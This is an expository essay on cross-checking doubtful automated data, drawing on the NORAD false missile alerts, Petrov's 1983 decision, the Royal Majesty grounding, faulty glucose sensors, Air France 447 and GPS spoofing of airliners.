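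The 1980 fault came from a failed 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other posts to prove the lines were open. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC nevertheless ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles 12 minutes after SAC's first warning, and the conference that followed ended 32 minutes after that warning. The same chip caused a second alert on June 6, despite a software change meant to catch a repeat.

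Air Force personnel told the senators' investigators that all the command posts had recognized the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the displays did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

The last two reasons depended on the kind of fault. A chip that inserts random 2s produces nonsense, but a test scenario produces a coherent attack, and in 1979 it appeared at several posts at once. Only the direct sensor data was a sound check on both occasions, because it bypassed NORAD's computers:

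| What officers could look at | Test scenario, 1979 | Failed chip, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD's own display | False | Correct |
| NORAD's data at the other posts | False | False |
| Data straight from satellites and Pave Paws | Correct | Correct |

Duty officers could also consult the direct data easily. The Department of Defense told President Carter that sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output.

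NORAD's crew were the people best qualified to spot the false missiles in 1980, but they were the only ones who could not see them, because their own screens took data by another route. The Department of Defense admitted that August, in *False Alerts* (1980), that the crew could not inspect what they were sending and had to assume that it matched what they saw. NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages, with an alarm for any that contained a warning, and changed the filler messages so that they no longer resembled an attack. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated at the White House describes another measure, a secure telephone line that stayed open between the command posts so that people could overrule a false display by voice.

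SAC also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data. Before June 1980, he could already make this comparison, but his instructions did not require it.

Checking warnings was already routine. Satellites detect natural heat sources as well as rockets, and the command posts held a conference whenever a detection needed explaining. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. An officer who saw missiles on a screen had probably taken part in many such conferences, most of them about detections that posed no threat.

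The officials' reassurance is open to doubt, partly because the account of how quickly everyone saw through the data comes from the people whose performance was under review. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) also reports Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan's criticism that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. An error during a test was plausible. In March 1980, the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles in training, and the apparent path of one prompted a conference of senior officers. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have been detecting real launches at the same time.

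Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite danger, that officers busy tracing stray data might mishandle a real attack that came at the same time. They also noted confusion at the posts after everyone agreed that the June 3 warning was false. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD confirmed that there was no threat.

NORAD built a $16 million test facility to keep simulated attacks away from the live system, according to the congressional audit office's report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981). NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 incident but had not received the money.

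### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow when its computer reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest" and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike." He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

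All five launch reports came from one new satellite system, so the later ones added little to the first. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) worked out in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, and that high clouds over Montana could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Each new report could have come from another cloud reflecting sunlight. They present this as a likely explanation, since nobody has confirmed that the clouds were there.

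Petrov asked another group of operators for a second opinion, although his instructions were to decide from the computer's readouts. They told him that they had registered no missiles. Soviet ground radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which might leave 15 minutes of warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. Petrov decided in less than five minutes. The operators' report was independent of the satellite, but if they were relying on those radars, it could not yet settle the question, because they would have seen nothing that early in a real attack either.

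That left him to judge whether the alert was plausible. He believed that the United States would begin a war with a massive strike, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. He knew that the system had flaws, and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking so cleanly. These were sensible reasons, but the one about the number of missiles worked only because the false alarm was small. NORAD's false alarms had shown hundreds or thousands of missiles, and an officer who reasoned the same way would have found them more believable.

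Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and said he was sure it was false only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. He also thought his colleagues, all trained as professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. He showed good judgement, but the outcome also depended partly on luck, both in who was on shift and in how many clouds reflected sunlight.

The evidence does not support the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The computer may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, and several levels of command above his would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time were to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, so a satellite alarm alone was not supposed to trigger a launch. But nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack, and he could not have known either.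 Podvig (2025) notes that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear incidents exist, and that historians rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. Both satellites detected heat, so some faults could still have affected both. But sunlight could not reflect off the clouds toward both at once, so the second satellite was an independent check against this fault.

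### Royal Majesty: 34 hours with a loose cable

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had far more time than Petrov and several sources that could have given them an answer. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last good fix, the compass heading and the ship's speed. The receiver could no longer correct for the wind and current that pushed the ship sideways.

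At 10:25 p.m. the next day, more than 34 hours after departure, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the ship was about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver did flag the fault, with a short alarm when it lost the satellites and then the letters "DR" in small type. But it continued to send positions to the autopilot, which treated them as satellite fixes. The ship appeared to be exactly on its planned track, and the officers had almost nothing to alert them to the fault.

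The autopilot compared the GPS position with one that it calculated by dead reckoning, and would have sounded an alarm if the two had moved apart. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed for the rest of the voyage. The check lost its independent source during the fault that it was most needed to detect.

The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position from radio stations on land and used a separate antenna. The officers plotted the position every hour, as good practice requires, but they took it from the GPS each time and kept the Loran as a spare in case the GPS failed. Spread evenly over the voyage, the error grew by:

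17 miles ÷ 34 hours = 0.5 miles per hour

Nobody would notice a half-mile shift between two plots on an ocean chart. But a comparison with a Loran position accurate to within a mile would have shown an obvious gap after a few hours, and the gap would have kept growing.

The crew had other chances to catch the error near the end. On the evening of June 10, the chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He mistook it for that buoy, but it marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that they had passed it. Lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the planned route, and later white water ahead. The depth sounder was working, but someone had left its alarm set to zero depth under the keel, so it could not give a warning.

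Radar and lookouts were independent of the GPS. The officers lost that independence when they used the GPS position to decide which buoy they were seeing, then counted the buoy as support for that position. For the sighting to be a real check, they had to identify the buoy by its light or markings before anyone consulted the plot.

The NTSB's probable cause listed first the officers' overreliance on the bridge system's automated features, and it also blamed the company for failing to train them on the system. Both findings are fair, but the officers' behavior is easy to understand. The GPS had been reliable on earlier voyages, and each uneventful crossing gave them another reason to skip a comparison that had never revealed a problem.

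### Glucose sensors that read low or high

In diabetes care, the reviewer is often the patient. A continuous glucose monitor uses a thin filament under the skin to measure glucose in the fluid between cells and sends a reading to a phone or pump every few minutes. Patients use these readings to decide when to eat and how much insulin to take.

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read falsely low for long periods. The US Food and Drug Administration published the figures the following month. About 3 million sensors in the United States were affected, all from one production line. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of serious injuries possibly linked to the fault, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all in other countries. These reports do not establish that the sensors caused the harm, and people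 who never suspected their sensor would not have filed one. In July 2024, Abbott had recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings.

A patient who sees a false low may eat sugar or skip insulin, which raises a blood sugar level that is already normal or high. Over many hours, too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A patient who sees a false high may take insulin they do not need, which can cause confusion or unconsciousness much sooner.

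Abbott and the regulator told patients to stop using the affected sensors, and advised them to do a finger-prick test before any treatment decision if a sensor reading did not match their symptoms or expectations. The finger-prick test counts as an independent source because it uses blood instead of the fluid under the skin, a disposable strip instead of the filament, and a separate measuring circuit. It has its own faults, such as reading high when there is sugar on the finger, but a badly made sensor would not cause them. The two readings will also differ somewhat when glucose is changing quickly, because the level in the fluid under the skin lags behind the level in the blood by several minutes.

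The advice depends on the patient first suspecting the sensor. Tiredness can accompany both high and low glucose, and some people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel when their glucose is low. Many patients are used to readings slightly below the usual limit of 70 milligrams per deciliter, so a false reading of 65 gives them no particular reason to doubt the sensor. A finger-prick at a set time, such as the first day of each new sensor, would not depend on anyone noticing a mismatch.

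Some patients connect the sensor to an insulin pump that adjusts the dose by itself. The automation and its reviewer then depend on one sensor, as on the Birgenair flight. Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50, the target is 110, and the true level is already 110. If the sensor reads 260, a full correction would be:

(260 − 110) ÷ 50 = 3 units

Those three units would be enough to lower glucose by 150, which is more than the patient's true level. Pumps limit their doses and usually correct in stages, so the real response would be slower but in the same direction. With a false low, the pump reduces or stops the insulin. The true level climbs while the reading stays low, so the pump keeps delivering too little.

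The pump also removes occasions for checking. A patient who injects insulin makes a handful of dosing decisions a day and can do a finger-prick before each one. A pump that adjusts every five minutes changes the dose up to 96 times during eight hours of sleep, and nobody reviews the changes. However, the pump's record of how much insulin it has delivered can help reveal a sensor error. If the pump has withheld insulin for hours and the reading has still not risen, either the patient is responding unusually that night or the sensor is wrong. Some pumps already alert the user after delivering their minimum or maximum for too long, and that is a good time to require a finger-prick.

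### Time, habit, cost and plausibility

These cases differ in how long people had and in what a check would have cost them:

| Case | Time to find the error | Best independent source | Effort of using it | How the false reading looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Minutes | Direct sensor data | A glance | Like a real attack |
| NORAD, 1980 | Minutes | Direct sensor data | A glance or a call | Erratic |
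| Petrov | Minutes | None that could answer in time | A call | Clear but oddly small |
| Royal Majesty | 34 hours | Loran-C | A few minutes | Normal |
| Glucose sensor | Minutes to days | Finger-prick | A minute and a test strip | Often normal |

The ship had a day and a half and still did worst, so differences in available time explain little of the outcomes by themselves. But a short deadline limits which sources are useful. A source that takes 15 minutes to respond would have been too slow for Petrov but fast enough for the ship.

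A better explanation is what the false reading looked like. An alarm makes people look for confirmation, and a missile attack is so unlikely and so serious that nobody would accept it from one screen without checking. A reading that shows a ship on its planned course doesn't prompt people to check. The readings that most need an independent check are therefore often the ones that give people no reason to make it, and a rule to check if something seems wrong will miss them.

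Habit can fill that gap if it includes a comparison. The Royal Majesty's officers were diligent about their hourly plots, but they were copying one source onto paper. The command posts met several times a day to ask whether a detection agreed with other evidence. For an error that grows steadily, a designer can work out how often people need to compare:

longest interval = (safety margin − error of the second source) ÷ rate at which the false reading drifts

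A ship that plans to pass 5 miles from a shoal, with a second source good to 1 mile and a drift of half a mile per hour, gives:

(5 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 8 hours

The crew would also need time to turn, so the interval should be shorter than that. Comparing the two receivers at each hourly plot would easily have been frequent enough. For errors that appear all at once, such as a false missile count or a badly made glucose sensor, the formula gives no useful interval. For these errors, the second source has to be displayed all the time, or the procedure has to require checking it before any action that would be hard to undo.

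The designer also has to consider what can happen while a check is under way. SAC could start its engines first and compare afterward because it could easily shut them down again. A patient who sees a low reading may reasonably take some sugar before finding the meter, since a real low can become dangerous within minutes. An unneeded dose of insulin is harder to reverse, so the finger-prick should come before the dose. The designer can let people take a harmless precaution at once and save the independent check for the next step, but if no such precaution exists, the check has to be quick enough to do before the first step.

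## Planning the handover when readings disagree: Air France 447

A ship's officer or a patient with a glucose meter can check a second source while the system keeps running. Pilots may not get that chance. When an aircraft's airspeeds disagree, the automation often stops at once, and the crew has to fly and look for the fault at the same time. The *handover*, the moment when automation stops and gives control to the reviewer, is one of four responses to doubtful data that a designer can choose:

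| Response | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Enough sound data remains, and stopping is dangerous | The remaining data may be wrong too |
| Hold a safe state | The fault is probably brief, and conditions change slowly | The state may not stay safe |
| Degrade in steps | Some functions do not need the doubtful data | The reviewer may not know which functions remain |
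| Hand over | The reviewer has information that the automation lacks | The reviewer may need more time than there is |

The choice depends mostly on how long the fault will last and how quickly the system becomes dangerous without control. A train can stay safe by stopping. An airliner has to keep moving, but in smooth cruise it can keep its wings level and its pitch and engine power constant for a while without an airspeed reading.

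The Airbus A330 that flew as Air France 447 used all four responses within seconds of each other. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes how the autopilot disconnected, handing control to the pilots. The engines stayed at their last power setting. The flight controls dropped from "normal law", in which the computers prevent a stall however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The flight director, which uses crossed bars on each pilot's display to show where to steer, stayed switched on and resumed its guidance whenever two airspeeds agreed. The pilots had to deal with all these changes at once, and no message identified the common cause.

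### From cruise to stall in 46 seconds

The aircraft was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night, with 228 people aboard. The captain had left for his rest period eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat was flying. He had 2,936 hours of experience, less than half as many as the copilot on the left, but the captain had implicitly chosen him as his replacement. The right-seat copilot was uneasy about the weather ahead and had wanted to climb above the clouds.

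Ice crystals entered the pitot tubes faster than the heaters could melt them, and the airspeed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. This kind of blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft rolls right. The right-hand copilot takes the controls, steers left and pulls the nose up |
| 5 to 8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
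| 11 seconds | The left-hand copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 18 seconds | The aircraft is climbing at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display recovers and shows 223 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and keeps sounding. The pilot selects maximum thrust and pulls up |
| About 1 minute | All three airspeeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
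| 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The ice cleared after about a minute. For the next 40 seconds the crew had three correct airspeed readings and a correct stall warning, but by then they no longer understood what the aircraft was doing.

The climb had used up their speed. An aircraft that climbs without spare thrust pays for the height as follows:

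new speed = √(old speed² − 2 × gravity × height gained)

At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, an A330 moves through standard air at about 461 knots, or 237 meters per second. A climb of 3,000 feet, or 914 meters, leaves:

√(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 196 meters per second

That is about 380 knots, not counting the extra drag of a raised nose. Flying slower requires a larger angle of attack, and in cruise the A330 is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers its stall warning.

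The BEA could not establish why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. Surprise probably explains the first pull. He was also struggling to control the roll, because alternate law had changed how the aircraft responded to sideways stick movements, though it had hardly changed the response in pitch. He may have been carrying out his earlier plan to climb.

A second false reading may have contributed to the climb. The A330-200 corrects its altitude for the airflow around its static ports, and the correction depends on the Mach number. When ice lowered the measured Mach number, the altitude on the right-hand display dropped by about 330 feet, although the aircraft had not descended. A pilot who had just taken over could reasonably have pulled up to regain that height. This would explain only the first few hundred feet of the climb.

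The same fault also corrupts the wind calculation. In BEA's example, icing lowers the indicated Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3. The computers still receive an accurate ground speed from the inertial sensors, so they calculate the difference as wind, and a 30-knot headwind becomes a 249-knot tailwind. Varela's program checks for this kind of mismatch.

### Why the stall warning stopped and came back

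The A330's stall warning compares the highest valid angle-of-attack reading with a threshold. The vanes that measure this angle need enough airflow to be accurate, so the designers prevented false alarms by having the system treat all three angle readings as invalid whenever all three airspeed readings were below 60 knots.

In the stall, the angle of attack rose above 40 degrees. Air met the pitot tubes steeply from below, and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, although the aircraft was descending at nearly 100 knots. Below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. About half a minute later, the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots, at least one angle reading became valid again, and the stall warning returned.

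The stall warning sounded when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and could stop when he pulled up. It came back ten times in the last minutes of the flight. At least twice, the pilot apparently reacted by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

The system discarded angle-of-attack readings that showed a real stall because the airspeed reading had failed its check. BEA found that the angle of attack exceeded the warning threshold every time the stall warning sounded.

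Icing cut the first stall warnings short. The angle-of-attack threshold for the warning is higher at low Mach numbers, so it rose to about 10 degrees when all three measured Mach values fell. According to the BEA's reconstruction, the second of the two brief warnings should have lasted about two seconds longer, and another should have followed.

The 60-knot limit made the captain's task much harder, because the stall warning stopped within seconds of his return, but it probably did not cause the crash. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it, and by the time it stopped, recovery was doubtful even for a crew that understood the situation.

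The reason neither copilot mentioned the warning is less certain. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The two short stall warnings may have seemed false. The speed scale no longer showed the stall speed, so the pilots could not visually confirm what they heard. A message on the central screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and the pilot seems to have feared flying too fast. He later said "I have the impression we have speed," cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have taken the aircraft's shaking as a sign of excessive speed, although on an A330 it occurs only near a stall.

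The displays showed the pilots their pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, but not their angle of attack. In the last recorded second the nose was 16 degrees up, as it might be in a steep climb. The aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at about 108, so its path pointed 45 degrees downward. Leaving wind aside, the angle of attack was:

16 + 45 = 61 degrees

### Why the flight director misled

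The flight director needed at least two airspeed sources that agreed. Its bars disappeared when it lost them and came back automatically when two sources agreed again. The autopilot and automatic thrust would have stayed off until a pilot re-engaged them.

Before the icing, the flight director bars had guided the pilots to hold their cruise altitude. They reappeared 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute. The pilot was already climbing at that rate, so the system appears to have based its target on his error. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, the bars returned with a target of 1,400 feet per minute and directed the pilots to raise the nose slightly. They stayed on the displays for almost the whole warning.

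A small label showed the new target, but neither pilot read it out. BEA thinks it likely that the bars influenced the pilot, though the recorders cannot confirm that he was following them. The bars had returned because two speeds agreed, without any check on whether a climb made sense. Their disappearance may have made them more believable, because a pilot who sees guidance vanish and then return can fairly assume that the computers have found good data.

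### Flying without airspeed

Pilots have a procedure for unreliable airspeed that does not require them to know which reading is right:

1. Disconnect the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust, so that none of them acts on bad data or displays guidance based on it.
2. If the flight is in danger, set a pitch and thrust from memory. For an A330 in cruise, these were 5 degrees nose-up and climb thrust.
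3. Once the aircraft is steady, look up the more exact pitch and thrust for level flight.
4. Compare the air data sources and find the faulty one.

Pitch comes from inertial sensors and thrust from the engines, so neither passes through the pitot tubes. Together they also determine the speed. In steady flight with the wings level:

angle of attack = pitch − climb angle

sine of climb angle ≈ (thrust − drag) ÷ weight

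If thrust equals drag, the aircraft flies level and the angle of attack equals the pitch. At that angle, lift equals weight at only one speed. An aircraft flying slightly too fast has extra lift, so it climbs and slows down, while one flying slightly too slow sinks and speeds up. If the pilot holds the pitch and thrust, the speed settles near the right value, as long as the wing is not close to a stall.

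James Albright, in Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 1*, argues that pilots should know these numbers by heart, because most large aircraft lose speed at high altitude if the nose is more than 5 degrees up. Flight 447 had been cruising at about 2.5 degrees. The pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds and later to 16. Those readings were a sign of trouble, and the instrument showing them was working. Albright doubts that more hand-flying practice would have helped and thinks the problem was a basic failure to understand the situation. The BEA gives more weight to training. Neither copilot had practiced this procedure, or any hand flying, at high altitude.

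The order of the steps matters because searching for the faulty source takes attention away from flying. On Flight 447, the left-hand copilot switched his colleague's display to the third air data source. He seems to have done it just before the original source recovered, and the false speed stayed on that display longer.

The procedure's main weakness is that the crew must first recognize that they need it. Air France's manual called for the memorized steps when a false speed "dangerously affected" the flight, and pilots tended to associate that with being near the ground. If they judged there was no danger, the follow-up checklist included no reminder to disconnect the automation. The procedure's French title, "IAS douteuse", means "doubtful airspeed". Some crews on other flights told investigators they had not used it because they had no doubt that the airspeed was wrong.

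The copilots had practiced losing airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but no warning messages appeared in that exercise, and many appeared on the real flight. A monitor in the flight control computers, designed to detect blocked pitot tubes, detected the blockage and triggered the change to alternate law, but the pilots saw only the change. As on the Birgenair flight, the messages listed the systems that had lost their data without identifying which data was wrong.

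### Thirteen other crews

BEA compared the accident with 13 cases in which A330s or A340s of five airlines lost reliable airspeed in cruise:

| Finding | Cases out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 |
| Aircraft stayed within safe flight limits | 13 |
| Evidence that the crew applied the memorized steps | 0 |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 |
| Crew did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed | 4 |
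| Crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event | 7 |
| Crew re-engaged it while two speeds agreed but were wrong | 2 |

These crews mostly kept a normal cruise attitude or descended. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, except in five deliberate descents after stall warnings, one of which was 3,500 feet. The longest continuous loss of reliable airspeed readings lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds.

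The flights offer evidence on each of the four responses. In two of them, the automatic thrust kept using the bad speeds and engine speed swung between 48% and 100%, which is a good reason to disconnect the automatic thrust. Holding the last thrust setting was steadier, and in five cases the crew left it there for more than a minute. But the last setting may be wrong for level flight. Flight 447's crew had just slowed down for turbulence, so the engines locked at about 84% when level flight needed 95%.

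Crews twice re-engaged the autopilot on wrong data, which shows that agreement between readings is a weak test. An autopilot using a falsely low airspeed may move the controls in ways that do not suit the aircraft's real speed. A designer could require a further check before the autopilot can re-engage, such as whether the airspeed is consistent with ground speed and wind. A fixed delay is simpler, but it would have to exceed three minutes to outlast the longest of these cases.

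There is no sign that any of the other 13 crews followed the procedure, so the Air France crew can hardly be blamed for not following it. The procedure was supposed to make this fault manageable, and regulators had classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major" rather than catastrophic, partly because they expected pilots to control the aircraft and diagnose the failure. BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities thought the risk was under control because earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths. They had not noticed that crews were coping without the procedure.

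Thirteen safe flights were also weak grounds for confidence. If one such event in five led to a loss of control, the chance of 13 safe ones in a row would be:

0.8¹³ ≈ 5%

So the record is consistent with a low risk, but it does not rule out a fairly high one. BEA also chose cases for which it could get recordings and crew reports, so the sample is not random.

The pilot's prolonged nose-up inputs turned a brief loss of data into a stall. In a simulation of the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left but its pitch and altitude changed little. The initial overreaction was not unique to him. When a Brazilian TAM A330 lost its airspeeds in 2003, both pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing down hard, and their altitude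 varied by less than 600 feet.

The simulation and the 13 flights suggest that the aircraft could have held a steady state for about a minute, giving the pilots time to understand the problem before they had to act. It would have needed a suitable thrust setting, because in alternate law the A330 can slow down until it stalls even if nobody moves the stick. The procedure's table supplies suitable pitch and thrust values, which a computer could apply while keeping the wings level until a pilot took over. This would fail if the inertial data were also wrong, or if the aircraft were already maneuvering when the fault began.

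### What changed afterward

Air France had begun replacing its pitot probes before the accident. Airbus had recommended a newer model from the French company Thales in 2007 and said it performed better in severe icing, but dropped that claim from its advice in November 2008. In February 2009, Thales tested the new model and found that it did perform better in ice, though no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft might meet. Air France modified its first aircraft on May 30, 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro.

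Air France finished fitting new Thales probes to the rest of its A330 and A340 fleet by June 11. That August, after an EASA directive, it replaced two of the three on each aircraft with probes from the US company Goodrich. It replaced the third by February 2010 on its own initiative. Each aircraft then had three probes of the same make again, which gave up some protection against a weakness common to all three, but the airline evidently preferred the Goodrich model.

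The history of these probes is a reason for caution. In 2001, French regulators ordered the removal of the A330's original probes, also because of ice or water, and the older Thales model was one of the two approved replacements. It met stricter requirements than the certification rules, but those rules did not reflect conditions at high altitude, where scientists still knew little about the size of the ice crystals. BEA asked for research into high-altitude clouds and for new test criteria based on the results.

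In the summer of 2009, Air France gave its crews an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed, including high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. From March 2010, captains had to name the copilot who would replace them during their rest. That copilot now sits on the left and monitors while the other copilot flies.

Wind-tunnel results are direct evidence that the newer probe resists ice better, at least in the conditions the tunnel can reproduce. The extra training session is weaker evidence of better performance in flight, because pilots who know that the airspeed readings are about to fail are not surprised when they do. A convincing test would count how often crews lose airspeed readings in cruise and how many of those crews now apply the procedure. BEA found that crews applied it in none of 13 cases, which would serve as a rough baseline. BEA also recommended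 that EASA make this kind of analysis of everyday incidents mandatory.

For the displays, BEA asked regulators to consider several changes:

- a message that tells the crew what the computers' monitors have detected, and not only which systems have dropped out
- flight director bars that stay off until a pilot switches them back on, and that disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning
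- a visual stall warning alongside the sound
- a stall warning that still works when measured speeds are very low
- an angle-of-attack indicator that the pilots can see

The first two changes would help in any handover. A reviewer who has just taken over needs to know which reading is in doubt, and advice that returns by itself after a fault can look more trustworthy than it is. The change to the stall warning involves a trade-off, because the 60-knot limit was meant to prevent false alarms. A designer could keep a similar limit on the ground and remove it in flight.

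### The dispute over responsibility

Three years after a French criminal court ruled on the accident, an appeal court reached a different view. Specialists did not recover the flight recorders from the ocean floor until 2011, and the trial did not open until 2022, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

In April 2023, the court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found that the companies had made errors of "imprudence" but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed the acquittal, and a second trial ran from September to December 2025.

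On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over 2009* (2026) reports that the companies deny criminal liability and blame pilot error. Airbus said the ruling contradicted both the prosecutors' submissions and the earlier acquittal. Air France noted that earlier decisions had twice ruled out its criminal liability.

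The central question is whether the companies' failings caused the deaths. The companies can point out that other crews had the same kind of fault and flew on safely, and that in simulation the aircraft stayed near its altitude when nobody touched the controls. The case against them is that pilots had repeatedly failed to use the procedure for this fault, that this crew had never practiced it at high altitude, and that the cockpit displays did not show them what the computers had detected.

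BEA's findings support both sets of facts, and its investigations do not assign legal blame. If "solely" refers to physical causes, it fits poorly with the findings, because BEA lists the pilot's inputs among those causes and also describes gaps in the regulators' rules and decisions. A court may still hold a company responsible for leaving its pilots unprepared, even when the pilots' errors contributed to the accident.

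Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. That court checks whether judges applied the law correctly and does not retry the facts.

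## Preparing for deliberately false data

When ice blocked Air France 447's pitot tubes, the airspeed readings dropped suddenly and no longer matched. An attacker who falsifies data can avoid such signs by choosing a value that looks normal and sending it to every sensor of the same kind at once. The attacker can also wait for a moment when a mistake would do the most harm.

Airliners now receive false data every day, mostly because armed forces broadcast false satellite navigation signals to mislead drones and missiles, and passing aircraft pick them up. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, found no example of a direct attack on a civilian aircraft. An attack aimed at airliners could be harder to spot than these side effects.

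### Why failure rates no longer apply

Voting relies on the assumption that sensors seldom go wrong together. Two GPS receivers on one aircraft pick up the same broadcast, so for false signals:

chance that both are wrong = chance of meeting a false signal × chance that both accept it

For two receivers of the same type, the last term may be close to 1. A third receiver would probably accept the false signal too, making the vote unanimous. The chance of meeting a false signal depends on the route and on what nearby armed forces are doing at the time, so laboratory tests of the receiver cannot measure it.

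Boeing has measured how often its long-haul aircraft run into interference. According to Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, software on 886 aircraft recorded GPS trouble on 90,532 of 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025. About 19% of the affected flights had position errors:

90,532 × 0.19 ÷ 305,510 ≈ 5.6%

That is about one flight in 18. Jamming can also degrade a position, so some of these flights probably received no false signals. Even if only a tenth of them received false signals, the rate would be 56 flights in 10,000, compared with the one in 10,000 assumed for a faulty sensor in the voting example.

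The rate can also change within months. OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in the first half of 2024 and 1,500 a day by that summer. A safety assessment based on the earlier figure would have been out of date by September.

Aircraft compare GPS with other sensors, but engineers designed those checks for failed signals, and Murphy describes their effectiveness against spoofing as "unquantified." When false data may be deliberate, a designer has to consider which sensors one attacker could reach, as well as how often each sensor fails.

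### Jamming and spoofing

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometers and are very weak when they arrive. *Jamming* drowns them out, so the receiver loses its position, which usually causes a flagged fault. *Spoofing* imitates them, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, which can be a silent fault.

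The European regulator, EASA, considers spoofing a greater risk than jamming because crews may not notice it at once. Its July 2026 bulletin for airlines and controllers, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, also warns that no cockpit alert distinguishes between the two.

GPS jamming can contribute to an accident. On December 25, 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, Russia, and its crew failed twice to land there in fog. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people aboard. Russia's president has said that Russian missiles aimed at a drone exploded near the aircraft. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* quotes two navigation specialists who believe the aircraft would have landed safely at Grozny if its GPS had worked.

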